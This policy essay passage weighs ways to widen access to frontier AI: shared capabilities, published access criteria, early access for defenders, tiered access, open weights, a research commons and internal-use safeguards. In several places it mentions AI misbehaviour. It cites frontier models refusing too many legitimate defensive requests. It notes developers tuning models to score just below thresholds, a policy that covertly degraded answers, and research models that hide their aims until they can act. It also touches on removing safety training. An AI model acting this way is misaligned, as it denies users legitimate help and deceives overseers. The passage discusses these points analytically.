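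Their best-known example is Poupatempo, or "time saver", which the Brazilian state of São Paulo launched in 1997. Before then, people had to visit several offices to get identity cards, driving licences and other documents, and often faced long waits. Those who could afford it paid a fixer, called a *despachante*, to deal with the offices. Poupatempo brought the services together in convenient, well-run centres. The old offices stayed open, but residents preferred the centres, and the state opened many more of them.

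Poupatempo offered fast service to people who couldn't afford the privileged access that fixers had sold. Anyone who stayed with the old offices could still switch, so losing demanding users was much less of a problem than in Hirschman's railway example. The state also learned that it could provide the same documents faster without first persuading every existing office to change.

A public bypass can also fail. In 2008, Rio de Janeiro began sending new police units, made up mostly of fresh recruits, into some of its poor neighbourhoods to avoid the habits of the existing force. Violence fell at first, but the programme later lost funding and public support, and much of the violence returned.

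São Paulo succeeded because the government designed the new route for the public and paid to expand it. A private clinic has no obligation to do either. Its patients may publish their data, as Sijbrandij did, and a hospital can then test whether the same methods work for others. But a clinic that makes its money from being exclusive has little reason to help hospitals copy its methods.

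## Ways to narrow the gap and what each one risks

São Paulo gave everyone faster access to identity cards, which are harmless. Widening access to AI is harder because some of its capabilities are dangerous. Each new holder of a dangerous capability weakens any monopoly on it, but could also misuse it or have it stolen.

Forethought strongly advises against letting a single actor hold a capability that could help someone seize power. Making it public would do most to prevent a monopoly, but terrorists and hostile states would get it too. Even under a total ban, anyone who got around it would be the only person with the capability. Forethought therefore wants several trusted bodies to share the most dangerous capabilities and monitor their use.

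Giving a capability to more organisations makes a monopoly less likely but increases the chance that the capability escapes. Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance a year of letting it escape. The chance of at least one escape in a given year is then 2% with one holder, about 10% with five and about 64% with fifty. A second independent organisation is enough to end a monopoly, and a fiftieth adds little protection. This favours having a handful of holders for the most dangerous capabilities. Those holders also have to answer to different people, because five agencies under one president would not protect against misuse by that president.

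### Sharing models among independent bodies

Forethought would share each kind of capability differently:

- Military: several government bodies should oversee development and use, but few others should have access.
- Hacking: defenders should get it first, with several parties monitoring them in case a dishonest one exploits flaws instead of fixing them.
- AI research: employees and auditors should have access, so that nobody can build in a secret loyalty that others can't detect.
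- Strategic planning: most people should have it. If that would be too disruptive, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have it.

Independent testing can work quickly. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot released the model. But testers usually need a company's consent to examine a closed model before release, so this check is not dependable. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, though AISI has since published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

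Forethought suggests using government contracts to give both sides a veto over especially dangerous projects. A government that buys AI for its army has more bargaining power than a testing institute.

Sharing access to advanced AI would become harder if a government merged the leading companies into one project. A single project might be easier to protect from spies, but no rival could check its systems. Forethought opposes a merger unless other risks make it necessary. If a merger happened, Forethought would want legislators and courts to oversee the project, and several organisations to sell access to its models.

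### Published criteria and a right of appeal

The US government's "trusted partner" programme gives companies early access to the strongest models. Many companies want to join, but the rules for membership are unclear, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards, in a letter the Office of Senator Schiff published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked whether a company facing restrictions would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. They also wanted officials to distinguish between an isolated way around a model's safeguards, a flaw the developer can fix, and a capability that is too dangerous in itself. They want Congress to eventually write the rules into law.

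Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), backed by 28 groups, also calls for publishing the rules but accepts that the government may need to keep some parts secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers. A standards agency would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work they do, and security officials would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this would take more time and money.

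Nobody has tried this system on frontier models. Clear criteria would let a small water company see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal, but wouldn't help one that failed to qualify. Publishing the exact tests could let a developer tune its model to score just below the threshold. Appeals would need to be fast, since the government's June restrictions ended within three weeks.

### A head start for defenders

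*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls for "differential access", which means giving defenders better access to AI hacking capabilities than attackers have. Developers would promote low-risk ones widely, check the identity of people using riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a select few. Access alone is not enough, because many defenders lack the money or expertise to use these tools.

In one version of the proposal, the model's owner, perhaps a government, would run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems and tell them what it found. A rural hospital could then benefit without using the model itself or hiring an AI specialist. It would still need someone to fix the flaws, and it would have to trust the owner with a list of its weaknesses.

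Project Glasswing provides the best evidence so far on early access. Organisations that control their own software can fix it quickly. Mozilla, for example, repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. But open-source software often depends on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic (2026) tracks these repairs on a public dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved the figures from May.

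| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week between those dates. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if nobody reported another. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many reports are recent and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. But a published patch protects only users who install it, and Anthropic's models have produced tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has reviewed yet.

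The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its results without seeing the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's dashboard now includes a partial remedy. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company publishes a code calculated from each finding before it can safely release the details, so that outsiders can later check that the two match. A match shows that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding afterwards, but not that another model would have missed it.

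### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. If defenders get a new hacking capability in month 0 and use it to find a flaw, by convention they give the software's maintainer 90 days to fix the flaw before they publish it. Users then need time to install the fix.

| Open-weight equivalent appears | Last month to report a flaw that needs 90 days to fix | Last month if users also need a month to install the fix |
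|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | Month 1 | Month 0 |
| Month 7 | Month 4 | Month 3 |

With a four-month lag, defenders have almost no time to search for flaws that take the full 90 days to fix. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, which leaves more time to search, but only where maintainers can keep up.

To use the time well, the developer has to choose and vet its partners before month 0. By month 4, the partners should have repaired the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software and sent out updates. Other organisations should have strengthened their general defences by then, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records of network activity. These precautions help even against flaws nobody has found. If the lag is seven months, defenders can use the extra three to reach smaller suppliers and follow up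 with users who haven't updated.

On either schedule, volunteers can't clear thousands of reports in time, factories can't replace all their old equipment, and the whole internet can't switch to new cryptography. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

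Glasswing shows how little time defenders have to fix flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed the same kind of hacking ability about five months after Mythos Preview. Nearly two months later, maintainers had patched only an eighth of the flaws reported in open-source software. Developers could give defenders more time by restricting a model for longer, but that would also prolong the advantage of everyone who already had access.

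AISI's figures cover only hacking, so they don't show how long governments have to prepare for a new biological capability. Developing a vaccine or passing a law on DNA suppliers could easily take longer than seven months.

### Tiered access by risk

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger models, with stricter checks as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and a record of each use would identify who was responsible.

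An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

For example, a moderately capable agent that could acquire resources and start other agents would go in the top tier, even if its developer called it educational.

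Toh and Jain don't report a trial of the system. Falling costs would also make its boundaries hard to maintain. A fixed boundary would eventually restrict models that a university could train itself. If regulators raised the boundary as the frontier advanced, they would lift restrictions on capabilities that might be just as dangerous as before.

Tiered access also works only on developers who follow it, and the US review plan exempts open models. Tiers could widen the gap they are supposed to manage, because an independent researcher with no organisation to vouch for them might have to use a weaker model than an equally skilled company employee.

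### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights does the most to break a monopoly on it. It also lets users keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs. Toh and Jain list Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among the supporters of open weights.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's software attacked it. According to the senators' letter, American frontier models refused too many of Hugging Face's requests to be useful for investigating the attack.

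Open-weight models give attackers the same freedom as other users. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Adding safeguards to an open-weight model before release may not help for long. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an older Meta model for under $200.

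Closed models have weaknesses too. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from Google and xAI. A developer can repair a closed model after such a discovery, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on the model's ability. Kimi K3 completed one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself. It failed to take full control in any of 41 tests against Chrome's JavaScript software, while the strongest models succeeded in about 20. As a compromise, developers could delay releasing weights until defenders have prepared, but every developer with a similar model would have to wait.

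### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a "research commons". It would give scientists from different institutions large amounts of computing power, advanced models and technical support, so they could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, fears that a few companies will otherwise decide what research others can do. He cites an Anthropic policy, dropped after criticism, that could secretly make answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing model.

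Konwinski's main precedent for a commons is the internet, which grew from a research network whose open protocols let anyone build on it. Frontier AI differs because each new model is expensive to train, and he admits that a commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. With a tenth of the leader's training budget, a commons would probably be more than a year behind, further than most open-weight models are. It could therefore do more by studying existing models, checking companies' claims and trying approaches that companies neglect.

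In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) also argues for public research capacity, so that universities can test companies' claims without depending on those companies. He warns that different AI products may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A commons that rented its computers from a large technology company would still depend on that company. The commons' effect on misuse would depend on who could join and whether it published dangerous models or methods.

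### Rules for models inside companies

Rules about release don't cover a model that its developer keeps for itself. Forethought recommends safeguards that apply even to a company's senior executives:

- Employees use powerful models through a system that records their requests, and reviewers look for suspicious patterns.
- Several people have to agree before anyone can use a model without guardrails.
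- Different teams control different stages of development, and more than one person reviews the code.
- The company stores a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone can detect later changes.
- Independent auditors search for secret loyalties, with access to the model's internals and training data.
- The company tells employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies what its internal models can do and how people are using them.

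Forethought also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, and AI systems that alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power.

Each safeguard has limits. A model's fingerprint reveals changes made after training, but not a loyalty built in during training. Researchers often retrain models for their work and could remove the guardrails in the process. Because the rules slow people down, managers have a reason to weaken them. Researchers have built models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but auditors still need better ways to detect such models.

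A determined leader might remove many of these protections. Forethought puts more trust in protections that a company can't cancel on its own, such as government oversight and contract terms built into the technology. But the more power officials have over companies, the more important it is for legislators and courts to check the officials.

### Medicine and biology

Wider access to AI models wouldn't remove the main obstacles to treatments like Sijbrandij's. Faster approval could help, but the FDA already accepts 99% of single-patient requests for unapproved drugs. Faster approval could help more with bespoke treatments. For personalised vaccines, a regulator could review the shared production method once, then check only the part that changes for each patient. This would save time, but a mistake in the method could harm everyone who received a vaccine made with it. Adopting Australia's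 faster system for starting trials, as Sijbrandij suggests, could also help patients without his contacts.

Sharing patients' data would make each treatment more useful to others. A public register could record every individual treatment before it began, so that failures were included too. But the register would put privacy at risk, because a person's genome reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it, and nobody can change their genome after a leak.

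Public funding would address the price directly. Providing a personalised therapy to 1,000 patients a year would cost $1 billion at Sijbrandij's figure of about $1 million per person, or $100 million at the $100,000 estimated for a human version of Rosie's vaccine. That is slightly more patients than the number of Americans who develop osteosarcoma each year. A health service might help more people by paying for trials first, since nobody yet knows which of these treatments work. Public money could also keep prices high if only a few companies can make the treatments.

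Screening DNA orders makes wider access to AI models safer, because someone with a dangerous design still has to obtain the DNA. It doesn't give anyone better access to AI or medicine. Extending the American rules to people who pay for their own research, as NTI proposes, would strengthen this check. Screening would remain useful however quickly models spread, but a determined buyer might split an order among suppliers, and a cautious supplier might refuse a legitimate amateur. Hacking has no equivalent checkpoint, because an attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection.

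### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Gap it mainly addresses | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing models among independent bodies | Model | Raises the risk of theft, but makes misuse by insiders easier to detect |
| Published criteria and appeals | Model | Little change, unless developers tune models to pass the tests |
| Early access for defenders | Model | Reduces it if they fix flaws in time |
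| Tiered access | Model, but may widen the gap for people without an organisation | Reduces it where developers comply |
| Open weights | Model, and part of the cost of using one | Increases it, and nobody can reverse the release |
| Research commons | Money and complementary inputs | Depends on what it publishes |
| Rules for internal use | Model | Reduces misuse by company leaders and staff |
| Faster approval | Complementary inputs: permission | Little change, but patients may face more risk |
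| Shared patient data | Complementary inputs: data | Creates a privacy risk |
| Public funding of therapies | Money | Little change |
| DNA screening | None | Reduces it |

Most of the AI proposals address access to models, which is only a small part of what a patient or a hospital lacks. By Sijbrandij's figures, an AI tool, sequencing and a personalised therapy together cost about $1,000,570, and making the AI tool free would save $20. The patient would still need a tissue sample, a doctor and a laboratory.

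Free access would help more with tasks that mainly require advice, such as understanding a scan report or writing a complaint. Even there, people who can already tell good advice from bad might gain most, as the more successful business owners did in Kenya. A hospital with a free hacking model would still need staff to repair the flaws the model found.

Money can't guarantee access either. A public grant could pay for a patient's treatment, but it couldn't make the only company with the drug provide it.
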